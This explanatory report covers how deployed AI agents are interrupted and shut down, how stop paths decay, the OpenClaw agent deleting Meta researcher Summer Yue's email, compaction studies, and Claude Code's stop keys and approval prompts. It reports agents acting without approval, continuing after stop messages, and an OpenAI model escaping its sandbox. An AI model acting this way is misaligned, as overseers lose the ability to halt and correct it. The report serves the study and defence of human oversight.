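# Keeping human override and shutdown working in deployed AI agent systems

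## How people stop a running AI agent, and how the means to stop it decay

In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, issue refunds and maintain servers, often for hours with nobody watching each step. Agents make mistakes, and users sometimes change their minds about a task, so anyone who runs an agent needs a way to halt it, correct it or turn it off.

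Those needs have separate names. Interrupting an agent means halting it in the middle of a task, with the option of resuming. Overriding it means replacing one of its decisions with a human one, or taking over the task. Shutdown ends the agent's run and prevents it from restarting, and a kill switch is a single control meant to shut down an agent, a feature or a whole fleet at once. Confusing them causes practical problems. For example, a manager who overrides one wrong refund corrects that refund but doesn't stop the agent from issuing another.

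To stop an agent, someone has to notice the problem, reach a person who is allowed to act, get into the right system and send the command. The command then has to reach every part of the agent. The stop path is this whole chain, from noticing the problem to confirming that the agent and its effects have halted. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, similarly argues that stopping is an institutional practice as well as a technical device.

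A stop path that worked when it was first built can fail months later, after ordinary changes that nobody connected with stopping. Some models have also interfered with their own shutdown in controlled tests, but the subject here is decay through routine operation, which can happen even when the agent is fully compliant.

### What a deployed agent consists of

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it is called the harness. Joshi (2026) describes harnesses in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, drawing on the experience of building one. The harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, runs any actions it specifies, sends back the results, and repeats this until the work is done. It runs the actions through tools, such as a command line, a web browser, or a connection to a payment service. To use these tools, the harness needs credentials: passwords, keys, or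 access tokens that expire after a set time.

Larger deployments add more parts. Jobs wait in queues until a worker, one of many running copies of the harness, picks them up. An agent may start subagents that each do part of its task, sometimes on other machines. Operators configure, start and stop all this from a control plane, a set of systems separate from those in which the agents work. The model often runs on another company's servers.

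Where people can stop an agent depends on the split between model and harness. As Perez points out, a model asked to send an email only outputs a request. The email is sent only when the program that holds the account executes that request. That program is conventional software, so closing its account or cutting its connection will halt it whatever the model produces.

### Six places to stop an agent, and what each leaves running

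The most obvious way to stop an agent is to send it a message in the conversation. The message can take effect no earlier than the agent's next step, when the model receives it. A command already in progress carries on, and so do subagents that never receive the message. Whether the main agent then halts depends on the model's behaviour. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) sets a strict standard for measuring this. An agent doing a routine server check receives a halt notice after its first or second command, and counts as stopped only if it issues no further commands. Messages are also poor proof of who sent them. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down and deleted its files for a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

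An interrupt in the harness does not depend on the model's response. In Joshi's specification, once the harness accepts a stop, it starts no new tools, sends no new requests to the model, withdraws any open request for approval, and stops the subagents. It may still leave the current tool running. In one mode of Joshi's own harness, pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately produced the result "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and finished its side effect in all three trials.

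An approval prompt also interrupts an agent, which is supposed to wait for a human answer. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, five of which can ask for approval before an action. In all five, the pause held only the action awaiting approval, while another action launched in the same step went ahead. Khan then ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one of the five, LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause, but none of the 331 independent actions scheduled for later steps did. How often this matters is less clear, because Khan found that in more realistic customer-service tasks models made their changes one at a time, which avoids the problem.

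Ending the process is a blunter method. It stops the harness and the loop that drives the model, but programs the agent launched separately may continue, as may scheduled tasks and jobs it has handed to subagents or left in a queue. Many deployments also use a supervisor program that restarts workers that have crashed or been killed. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a program configured to begin a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so that stopping the agent starts new work. The example is about test environments, but the same thing could happen elsewhere.

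Revoking an agent's credentials removes its access but leaves it running. This can take effect slowly, because some services accept a token until it expires without checking with the issuer whether it is still valid, and a job that a service has already accepted may run to completion. If the agent uses the login of the employee who started it, revoking that login also locks out the employee. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials that expire automatically.

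People can block an agent's tools or network access without knowing what it is trying to do. Lu gives the example of a network rule that shuts off the public internet. However, a block leaves the model and harness running, and Perez warns that the harness may retry, substitute another tool or send the task through a different channel. Blocking one tool is therefore weaker than blocking everything except an approved list.

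The broadest measure is to disable the whole fleet. This halts every agent the control covers, including healthy ones that customers may depend on. How much it stops depends on where it acts. If the operator cuts off the model, the harnesses keep running and tool calls already issued may still go through. Perez's list of places to stop an agent extends down to the processors and the electricity supply, but chip makers, data centres, utilities or regulators mostly control these, and cutting the power can corrupt the logs that investigators need afterwards.

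None of the six reverses what the agent has already done in other systems. Recipients still have the messages it sent, and its payments and database changes remain until somebody corrects them.

### Immediate stops, controlled stops and the safe state

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains for users of its robot arms. Category 0 removes power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the power on. Power may go off only slightly later in a category 1 stop than in a category 0 stop. In the manual for the IRC5 robot controller, *Protective stop and emergency stop* describes a category 1 stop in which the motors brake the robot for about one second before the power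 goes off.

According to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor, stop categories 0 and 1 are acceptable for a shutdown in the event of danger, while category 2 is only for changing the operating mode. Kollmorgen, which makes drives and motors, adds that the choice of category must be based on a risk evaluation of the machine, and that resetting the stop must not itself create a hazard.

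Ways of stopping an agent correspond loosely to these categories. Killing the process and revoking its credentials at the same time resembles category 0. In a category 1 stop, the harness would accept no new work, finish or reverse the current step, record its progress, and then lose its access. An ordinary interrupt, which leaves the session open and the credentials valid, is closest to category 2. By this comparison, the stop button in a chat window is a kind of stop that machine builders are not allowed to rely on in an emergency. The comparison fails for jobs the agent has started on other computers. Cutting the power to a motor removes what drives the machine, but killing the agent's process does not stop those jobs.

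A controlled stop aims at a safe state, the condition in which a halted system does no further harm. For a robot arm this is usually standing still. A chemical plant is harder, because the running process holds heat and pressure in check and an abrupt halt can release them, so operators bring the plant down in a fixed order. Perez uses this case to show that some systems survive only certain kinds of stop. (The EU's AI Act requires certain systems to halt "in a safe state" without defining the term.)

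The danger in stopping an agent usually comes from half-finished work. If an agent stops after paying a customer but before recording the payment, the next run may pay again. Khan reproduced this type of fault in the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph. The framework restarts an interrupted step from its beginning, so an action taken just before an approval pause happened again when the workflow resumed. Three other frameworks avoided the duplicate by keeping a record of completed work. For cases where no such record exists, Joshi proposes labeling the interrupted action's outcome as unknown and having the agent check before repeating it.

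The order of the steps in a shutdown also matters. In Lu's design for a coordinated shutdown, the controller first disables any task that the loss of the agent would trigger. If a service has to continue, a trusted replacement takes over before the agent stops. A separate verifier then checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access, so that confirmation doesn't depend on the stopped agent's own report.

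### Six ways a stop path decays

On most days nobody uses the stop path, so a break in it goes unnoticed until someone tests the path or needs it. Engineers call this kind of hidden fault in a standby function a dormant fault. Many dormant faults come from configuration drift, the growing gap between a system's intended and actual setup as small changes accumulate.

The means to stop an agent often decay when a team adds a component that does not respond to the stop signal. The team may never touch the stop code, and the change can be small. In Khan's cancellation tests, a tool running on a separate worker thread in five Python frameworks completed its action after the caller had been notified of the cancellation. Khan also ran the same tool as a cooperative routine, which yields control at intervals, in three of those frameworks, and there it stopped cleanly. A developer who moves a slow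 tool onto a worker thread to improve response times therefore also changes what the stop button does. The damage in these tests was limited to the one action in progress, but a whole pool of workers that does not respond to the signal can do damage beyond a single action.

Stop instructions given in conversation can get buried in the agent's context, the text the model receives with each request. When a long task fills the available space, the harness performs context compaction, replacing the older conversation with an automatic summary. Joshi warns that free-form summaries drop constraints, and that rules kept only in the first message end up farthest from the newest text. Some losses are hard to foresee. In one of Joshi's probes, a decision the user had made by clicking an option disappeared at compaction because the harness had stored it as a tool result and preserved only typed messages.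 Joshi's solution is to reload standing rules from their source file after every summary.

Stopping an agent also depends on people, who can receive more alerts and prompts than they can heed. After an incident someone lowers the alarm threshold, the false alarms multiply, and the team mutes the channel. Similarly, a person who has approved a long run of harmless commands stops reading the approval prompts. Cutting the number of alerts helps only up to a point, because vigilance also fades when a process rarely demands any action, as Perez reports from research on human oversight. People can also fail to stop a process when a clear rule requires it. Pilots are required to break off an unstable landing approach and go around, but a Flight Safety Foundation study cited by Perez found that they did so in only about 3% of such approaches.

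Emergency access can unintentionally come to depend on the system that has failed. Moving every internal tool behind one company login is sensible security practice, but it means people need that login to reach the stop button. Organisations therefore keep break-glass access, an emergency route that bypasses the normal login or approval and leaves a log entry. This route can fail too if the emergency password is in a vault that opens only with the company login, or if the instructions are on an internal site that is down.

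Agent inventories and contact lists go out of date as staff change and companies reorganise. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert, speaking to IT Brew, advises companies to list all their agents and divide them into small groups that they can control locally. The advice is sound, but such a list is accurate only when someone has just checked it, and any agent missing from it keeps running after a stop. A shutdown can also stop too much. Lu observes that incomplete task records make it harder to stop only the affected work, so a shutdown may interrupt unrelated tasks. Operators who expect this disruption may hesitate to shut an agent down.

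Finally, emergency code that nobody runs becomes incompatible with the software around it as that software changes. Joshi found something similar in a harness that could run in more than one mode. The default mode passed its tests, but a comparison across modes showed that 32 recorded baselines and six test files were failing in the other mode, which nobody had noticed. This is one developer's account of one program, and the failing mode was not an emergency function. Still, a stop routine is used even less often than an unpopular run mode, and a fault in it can last from one test to the next.

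### An invented example: the refund agent

In this invented case, a retailer runs an agent that reads customers' complaints and issues refunds through a payment provider. In January, its stop path begins with a monitor that raises an alert when refunds per hour pass a set level. The alert goes to a chat channel that pages the on-call engineer. She logs in to the agent console with a dedicated account and presses stop. This sets a stop flag, a shared on/off record that every harness reads before each tool call. The check is fail-closed, so a harness that cannot read the flag also stops.

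Pressing stop also prevents the agent from obtaining new access tokens. Every refund passes through a tool gateway that rejects calls without a valid token, and each token lasts 15 minutes. A worker that missed the flag would therefore lose access within 15 minutes. The console displays "stopped" when every worker on its list is idle.

Over the next ten months, different teams make five changes.

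| Change | What the team tested | Effect on the stop path |
|---|---|---|
| A second pool of workers joins, on newer code that does not read the flag | Refunds are correct and the pool handles the load | The pool works on after a stop, and the console's list omits it |
| The company reorganises its chat channels, and the alert still goes to one that is now archived | The alert fires at the right level | Nobody receives a page |
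| The console moves behind the shared company login | Current staff can get in and former staff cannot | A login outage shuts operators out |
| Failed refunds move to a separate queue, where a small program retries them | Every failed refund eventually goes through | Retries continue without a flag check |
| Access tokens last 12 hours instead of 15 minutes | Long jobs no longer fail halfway | The gateway can accept calls for up to 12 hours after a stop |

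Each change passes its own tests, and none of those tests involves pressing stop. Each change also removes a backup that would have limited the damage from another. In January, short-lived tokens would have contained a worker pool that ignored the flag. The engineers who extended the tokens' lifetime reasonably assumed that the flag would stop every worker.

At 14:00 one day in November, a faulty price file causes the agent to start refunding double the correct amount. Five minutes later, an alert goes to the archived channel. At 15:10 a support clerk notices the pattern and makes calls until she reaches the on-call engineer. The shared login is down, so the engineer cannot open the console and press stop until 15:40.

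The first pool halts within seconds. All the workers on the console's list are now idle, and the display changes to "stopped". The second pool keeps issuing refunds at its usual 240 an hour, and the retry program resubmits any that fail. With the old tokens, the second pool could have issued at most 60 more refunds. A token issued at 15:39 is now valid until 03:39, long enough for almost 2,880 refunds.

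The engineer has no reason to doubt the display, so she closes the incident. The agent is still running, but the evidence is in the payment provider's records, where new refunds keep appearing. To stop them, she would have to get the agent's identity blocked at the gateway. She would also need the retry queue emptied, or the refunds waiting there would go out once access returned.

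## The email agent that kept deleting after being told to stop

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X that an AI agent was clearing out her email inbox and that she had been unable to stop it from her phone. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as email. Yue's copy ran on a Mac mini, and she sent it instructions through a messaging app. She had told the agent to wait for her approval before acting, but it acted without her approval and continued after she told it to stop.

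### What Yue documented and what others inferred

Willison's weblog (2026) quotes Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation with the agent. She had asked it to check another inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The screenshot shows it running terminal commands to find and trash mail. One command, labelled "Nuclear option", covered everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 PM Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. She then ran to the Mac mini. She later told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine (Hindustan Times, *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*).

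The amount of mail affected is less certain. In its reply to that message, the agent said it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* reports at one point that the agent deleted all her emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete. "Hundreds" fits the screenshot best, but it is the agent's own count.

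Yue said that the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her original instruction. This is plausible but unconfirmed. The screenshot shows the commands and her messages, but not the summary that replaced the earlier conversation, which would settle the question. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, when another user suggested that standing instructions to be proactive might be to blame, Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something.

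The agent's reply also included "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is poor evidence for or against Yue's explanation. Her question had just restated the rule, so the model could have given this answer whether or not the summary had kept the rule.

Commentators went further than Yue did. Several cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* thought a rule given in the chat was almost certain to be lost eventually. The Indian Express inferred that without the rule, the agent fell back on cleaning the inbox as its main goal. The newspaper also wrote that the agent had lost the command to stop during compaction, but Yue's posts describe only the loss of the original approval rule.

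### How compaction loses an instruction

A language model keeps no memory of its own between requests, so an instruction counts only while it is in the context that the harness sends. An email agent's context also holds the text of every message it has opened, and it fills quickly. The model can accept only a limited amount, its context window, measured in tokens (short pieces of words). Compaction makes room in four steps:

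1. The harness counts the tokens and starts compaction when they pass a threshold. Harnesses usually set it at 90–95% of the window, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. *Slipstream* (2026) describes systems that start much earlier, because models become less accurate as the context grows.
2. The agent pauses, and a model, usually the same one, writes a summary of the work so far.
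3. The summary replaces the conversation.
4. The agent resumes. Whatever the summary left out no longer reaches the model, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out.

An instruction such as "ask before acting" can disappear at the second step. To let the work continue, the summary records what the agent has done and what remains, which leaves out the approval rule. Salle and colleagues suggest this happens because models keep the information they need to continue a task, whereas a constraint is needed only to continue it correctly. An agent can often recover lost facts by reopening the files or emails, but a rule that the user typed into the chat exists nowhere else.

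Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on Yue's case. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to suggest deletions from an inbox but not to act until told. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it into a summary and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted emails in none of the 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of them afterwards. In one of those 30, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails instead of suggesting deletions, and the agent deleted ten.

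The rule survived in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent made an unauthorised deletion in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was lost (37%), compared with two of the 25 where it survived (8%). Losing the rule therefore made a violation much more likely. The 100 sessions combined 20 random seeds with five wordings of the "continue" message, so they are not 100 independent trials.

Long conversations make models less reliable, so length alone might explain such failures. Chen (2026) tested this in *Governance Decay*. In each task the agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later a request that would break it. Across seven models, the violation rate was 0% with the rule in view and 30% after one compaction. One model, GLM-5.1, was also given a long conversation without compaction, and it never broke the rule. It broke the rule 60% of the time when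 the conversation was replaced with a summary that omitted the rule, and 0% of the time when the rule was put back into the same summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) found the same pattern in five models. Compaction did no harm when the summary kept the constraints.

Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short, so the 30% figure does not predict ordinary use. As the limit tightened from 300 words to 15, violations rose from 7% to 28%. Violations also depended on which model wrote the summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with summaries written by a DeepSeek model. A team that switches to a cheaper summariser could therefore make its agents break rules more often, even if it changes nothing else.

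Newer models do better, but not uniformly. Salle and colleagues gave coding agents three rules against cheating on a programming task. The instructions for summarizing the context at each compaction explicitly said to keep constraints. On average, the first summary still dropped about one of the three rules, and the tenth was missing about two, because each summary builds on the last and nothing restores a lost rule. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per compaction, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. The lost rules did not explain the cheating, which began before the first compaction.

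The same group extracted 269 user constraints from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them, but it lost 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone, compared with 6% of those about what to build. Wang and colleagues found much lower retention, 17% on average, but they mostly tested smaller models and placed each rule in long conversations, many of which were assembled from shorter ones on similar topics. How often an agent loses its rules depends on the model, the summary prompt and the conversation, so operators would have to measure it on their own system. In both studies, the kind of instruction Yue gave was at risk of being lost.

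### Why a typed "stop" may not stop the agent

A lost approval rule could explain why the agent began deleting, but not why it continued after Yue's messages, which were new and clear.

The stop messages may have waited longer than a single step to reach the model. Some harnesses hold a typed message until the agent finishes its whole turn, which can take many commands. One command in Yue's screenshot carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If that command contained a loop, it could have kept trashing mail without another request to the model, and a stop message would also have had to wait for the loop to end. The screenshot does not show when each message reached the model.

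Another possibility is that the model received the messages and continued anyway. A stop message is more text for the model to process alongside the task. In the server-check experiments in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, received a halt notice in the conversation partway through the task. They acknowledged it in all 20 trials but never stopped, running about 2.5 more commands on average. They typically finished the check and then mentioned the request to halt. When the notice appeared in the output of a command instead, they did not acknowledge it at all. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials even with the notice in the less visible command output, so the result depends heavily on the model. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, rightly counts an agent that acknowledges a stop but carries on as unsafe.

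The wording of a stop command may matter too. Tom's Hardware reported that readers told Yue OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". A built-in command can bypass the model, but only if the harness recognises it. If OpenClaw matched only the bare word, "STOP OPENCLAW" would have gone to the model as ordinary text. Nobody has shown that this happened, but a person in a hurry can't be expected to remember the exact form of a command.

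### OpenAI's findings on long runs

In July 2026 OpenAI reported a related problem in a model trained to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) states that its models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts", meaning long runs. When OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions, it stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI gives no figures for either claim and does not link the forgetting to compaction. Some of the failures had little to do with memory. In one case the user had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a submission on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox,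 the restricted environment meant to block outside access.

OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole run instead of one action at a time and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. In Yue's case, a monitor that still had her original request could have paused the agent at the first deletion, before she noticed anything.

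OpenAI tested its safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine, but it timed out. OpenAI warns that a replay may not reproduce the original misbehaviour. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. The company is now tuning the monitor to interrupt less often. Each change could also make the monitor miss more misaligned actions, so OpenAI would need to repeat the replay test after each one.

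### What the remedies leave open

One remedy is to pin the instruction so that it is never summarised. In Chen's version, the harness stores the rules separately and inserts them word for word after every compaction. This brought violations back to 0% in all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. In a separate test, the agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions, so pinning did not make them overcautious. However, pinning works only for a rule that someone can quote, and an understanding that builds up over several messages may never be stated as a rule. A pinned rule is also still only text, so another message can undermine it. When Chen added a recent message posing as an operator's update that cancelled the rule, violations rose to 17%, and labelling the rule as impossible to override reduced them only to 10%.

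The system also needs a way to identify the rules to pin. Wang and colleagues used a small second model that reads each user message and adds any constraint it finds to a list. Although the list kept far more of the constraints than the summaries did, it still missed 5% to 10% of them.

Users can also repeat the rule after compaction. When Wang and colleagues did this in the inbox experiment, sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13 per 100. Chen's pinned rules did better, possibly because the summaries in the inbox experiment had already recast the job as deleting emails. Neither study tested this explanation. Repeating the rule also requires the user to know that compaction has happened.

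After the incident, Yue's agent wrote her rule into MEMORY.md, a file of standing notes. The file survives compaction, as Tom's Hardware reports, but the notes help only if they are in the model's context. Chen found that compaction raised violations by 45 percentage points when the rule came from a memory entry in the conversation, almost as much as the 50 points for a rule the user had typed. Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message, the operator's fixed instructions, which the harness kept intact. This supports Joshi's advice to reload standing rules after every summary.

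A harness can also enforce the approval rule itself by refusing to delete anything until it has a record of the user's consent, and no summary can remove this check. But it is difficult to cover every route to the mailbox. Yue's agent worked through terminal commands, so a check on a dedicated "delete email" tool would have missed them. For a task that only calls for suggestions, read-only access to the mailbox would be simpler and safer. When the agent needs to delete email, the check depends on a person reading each approval prompt.

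None of these measures ends a run that has already gone wrong. For that, the user needs a stop control outside the chat that makes the harness end the run without going through the model. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* compared this approach with leaving the decision to the model, using a simulated task and six models. All 120 runs stopped when the harness ended the loop on detecting the halt notice, but only 28 of 120 did when the models decided. The harness result is unsurprising because the program was written to stop at the notice, and it covers only actions that pass through that loop.

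Yue had such a control, but only at the Mac mini. A stop button on her phone that bypassed the chat would have saved her from running to the computer, if the phone could still reach it. The button would also have to stop commands already in progress, which is easy to get wrong. In Joshi's harness, a command kept running if its run was killed just after claiming its lock (a marker that prevents two runs from colliding) but before it was ready to handle a stop signal.

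## Stop keys and approval prompts in coding agents

Coding agents usually have the control that Yue lacked on her phone, a key that makes the harness interrupt the agent without any input from the model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which developers can run in a terminal, the key is Esc. Claude Code also has approval prompts, which let the user refuse a command before it runs. Anthropic's dated changelog (Anthropic, 2026) makes it possible to trace both controls as new features arrived. Esc came to stop a smaller part of what was running. Users approved nearly every prompt, and many saved rules that kept prompts from appearing.

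### What Esc stopped at each stage

On 17 April 2025, a Claude Code release let users interrupt the agent immediately by pressing Esc once, even in the mode where it accepts edits without asking. There was little else to stop at the time, because the agent waited while each command ran and the harness killed commands that ran too long. Over the following year, Anthropic added ways for work to continue outside the main conversation and changed the stop keys several times.

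| Date | Change | Consequence for someone trying to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2025 | In the transcript view, Esc closes the view instead of interrupting | The first press may not interrupt anything |
| 7 August 2025 | Ctrl+B moves a shell command to the background | The command can outlast the agent's turn |
| 15 October 2025 | Long-running commands move to the background automatically | A command can be there without the user having put it there |
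| 6 December 2025 | Agents can run in the background | There may be several agents to stop |
| 18 February 2026 | Esc stops only the main conversation, and Ctrl+F replaces a double press of Esc for ending background agents | Esc leaves background agents running |
| 17 March 2026 | A message sent to a stopped agent restarts it instead of returning an error | A stopped agent may start again |
| 25 March 2026 | Ctrl+X Ctrl+K replaces Ctrl+F | The old key no longer ends anything |
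| 17 April 2026 | Esc also cancels the next run of a repeating task | One press covers more than before |

The 18 February change had a sensible purpose, since someone who interrupts the main conversation to correct a misunderstanding rarely wants to lose the other agents' work as well. But it split the stop action in two, so a user in the habit of pressing Esc twice could now stop the conversation and leave the other agents working.

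*Claude Code February 2026 Updates* (2026) explains that Ctrl+F needed two presses within three seconds to prevent accidental kills. Almost immediately after introducing this arrangement, Anthropic had to fix a bug that made the program silently ignore both Ctrl+C and Esc while background agents were running, according to *Claude Code v2.1.49 Released* (2026). The fix seems to have let users end the agents again by pressing either key twice. A week later, Anthropic fixed Ctrl+F, which had not been clearing the queue of waiting commands properly.

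Anthropic replaced Ctrl+F as the shortcut for stopping background agents after five weeks, because many terminal programs use that key to move the cursor forward. It also let users assign the command to a key of their own. A team's written instructions could therefore have gone out of date twice in five weeks, and could still be wrong for a colleague who had chosen a different key.

Repeating tasks had a similar problem. The /loop command, which Anthropic added on 7 March 2026, runs a prompt at a set interval, for example to check a deployment every five minutes. For almost six weeks, pressing Esc did not cancel the next run. From 15 April, quitting the program did not permanently stop the tasks either, because reopening a saved conversation restored any that had not expired. In November 2026 Anthropic added a safeguard for loops in which the agent chooses its own intervals. These loops now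 end if the agent finishes a turn without scheduling another run. Previously the harness scheduled one as a fallback.

### Where the signal can get lost

Between the key and the last running program there are several handovers, and Claude Code has had bugs at most of them.

In an ordinary terminal, Ctrl+C makes the operating system send an interrupt signal to the running program. Programs with elaborate interfaces often switch this off and read the keys themselves, so a key press does nothing until the harness processes it. The harness must also interpret the key by context, since Esc also closes views and clears selected text. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists an April fix for a misleading hint, which showed "esc to interrupt" beside "esc to clear" when the user had selected text. In another release, Anthropic fixed a fault that disabled Esc, Ctrl+C and Ctrl+D while the /share command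 was uploading.

Once the harness accepts the interrupt, it has to cancel its request to the model. If the reply is streaming, the harness can close the connection mid-reply. Some requests return the whole reply at once, and Anthropic did not improve Esc's handling of those until March 2026. A late reply is fairly harmless if the harness discards it without running any actions it contains.

Shell commands are harder to stop. The harness starts a shell, the shell starts the command, and the command may start more programs. Killing the shell does not necessarily kill the programs started from it. On Linux and macOS, the harness can put them all in one process group and send the signal to the whole group, but a program that has moved into its own group won't receive it. Programs can also ignore a request to exit, and the harness then has to force them to end. None of these signals reaches jobs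 on other computers.

Claude Code has repeatedly left processes running after they should have stopped. Many of its extra tools come from separate helper programs called MCP servers. In June 2025 Anthropic twice fixed bugs that left these servers running after the user quit. In January 2026 it fixed a timeout that failed to kill a server's process. In February it fixed a macOS bug that let Claude Code keep running after the terminal disconnected, which meant that closing the window had not reliably stopped the agent.

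A harness needs an accurate list of its subagents to stop them, because each makes its own model requests and runs its own commands. In March 2026 Anthropic fixed a fault that made background subagents invisible after compaction, which could cause duplicates to be launched. The same release fixed a fault that left agents marked as "running" when their clean-up hung. Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026) describes a new screen that lists every session and shows which are running, finished or waiting for the user. Like the refund agent's console, the screen depends on complete records. *Compare Versions*, a collection of release notes, lists a later fix for reopened conversations that did not report the subagents still running when the program last exited.

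A turn that the user has successfully stopped can also run again later. In one release, Anthropic fixed a bug in which a background session stalled, the software restarted it, and the restarted session reran a turn the user had cancelled with Esc. Presumably the restart code had no record of the cancellation. Tests of automatic recovery would not normally include pressing Esc, so they could miss this kind of bug.

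A hook is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as after every file edit, and the user may have forgotten it is there. Some hooks run when the agent is about to finish and can make it continue. Such a hook could once keep the agent running forever, but Anthropic now ends the turn after eight consecutive blocks. Hooks from an uninstalled plugin also used to keep running until the next session, a fault Anthropic fixed in March 2026. Since November, if a new message interrupts the turn during a tool call and the call then finishes, the hooks that follow it still run, for up to ten seconds. A user may want this from a hook that records changes, but it means programs can start after an interrupt.

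A changelog shows that a bug existed, but not how many people encountered it or whether anyone lost work. It also makes a company that documents its fixes look worse than one that doesn't. The entries do show that, as the program grew, the stop key needed repeated fixes in places far from the code that handles it.

### Approving by habit

Refusing an approval prompt can prevent harm that Esc would be too late to stop, but users have to read the prompt first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August 2026, the figure in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) was 97%.

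A high approval rate does not in itself show that users are inattentive. If 97% of the proposed commands were acceptable, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but contrasts them with Claude's proposed plans, which users reject 39% of the time. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, however, so the difference in rejection rates may reflect the quality of the proposals as well as how carefully people review them.

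An experiment gives stronger evidence. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, without running anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

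The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may read prompts more carefully when their own files are at risk. Testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would exaggerate the decline. But even developers five times as careful as the testers would miss about a third of the dangerous commands.

### How saved rules remove the prompt

Users who tire of a prompt can tell Claude Code not to ask again. This saves an allow rule, and later commands that match the rule run without a prompt. The rule matches the text of a command, which may not show clearly what the command does.

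Suppose a developer saves the rule `Bash(python:*)` so that the agent can run tests without asking. The rule covers any command that begins with "python". Later, the agent writes a script to clear out old data and runs it with Python. No prompt appears, and the script deletes the wrong folder, even though the developer wanted the prompts to catch file deletions.

Rules of this kind are common. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that are nearly as permissive, but does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Either about half or about a quarter of users had therefore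 effectively switched off the prompt for anything the agent could write as a script. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which skips permission prompts.

The rules accumulate because saving one is quick and removes an annoyance, while nothing reminds the user to delete it. Users can easily overlook a missing prompt. Since April 2025, Claude Code has also let teams save shared rules with a project, so people can inherit rules they never chose. In February 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to suggest a separate rule for each part of a command chain when a user always allows the chain. This is more precise than treating the chain as a single command, but each rule also applies when the agent uses that part elsewhere.

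An allow rule that looks narrow can cover more than its author intended. The find command searches for files, but one of its options deletes whatever it finds and another runs a second command on the results. Until 17 April 2026, a rule allowing find also approved both options. That day's release also fixed deny rules, which had failed to match a forbidden command if the agent wrapped it in another one, such as sudo. Earlier that month, Anthropic had fixed a bug that kept allow rules active after an administrator removed them, until someone restarted the program. The administrator would have had no obvious sign that running agents were still using the old rules.

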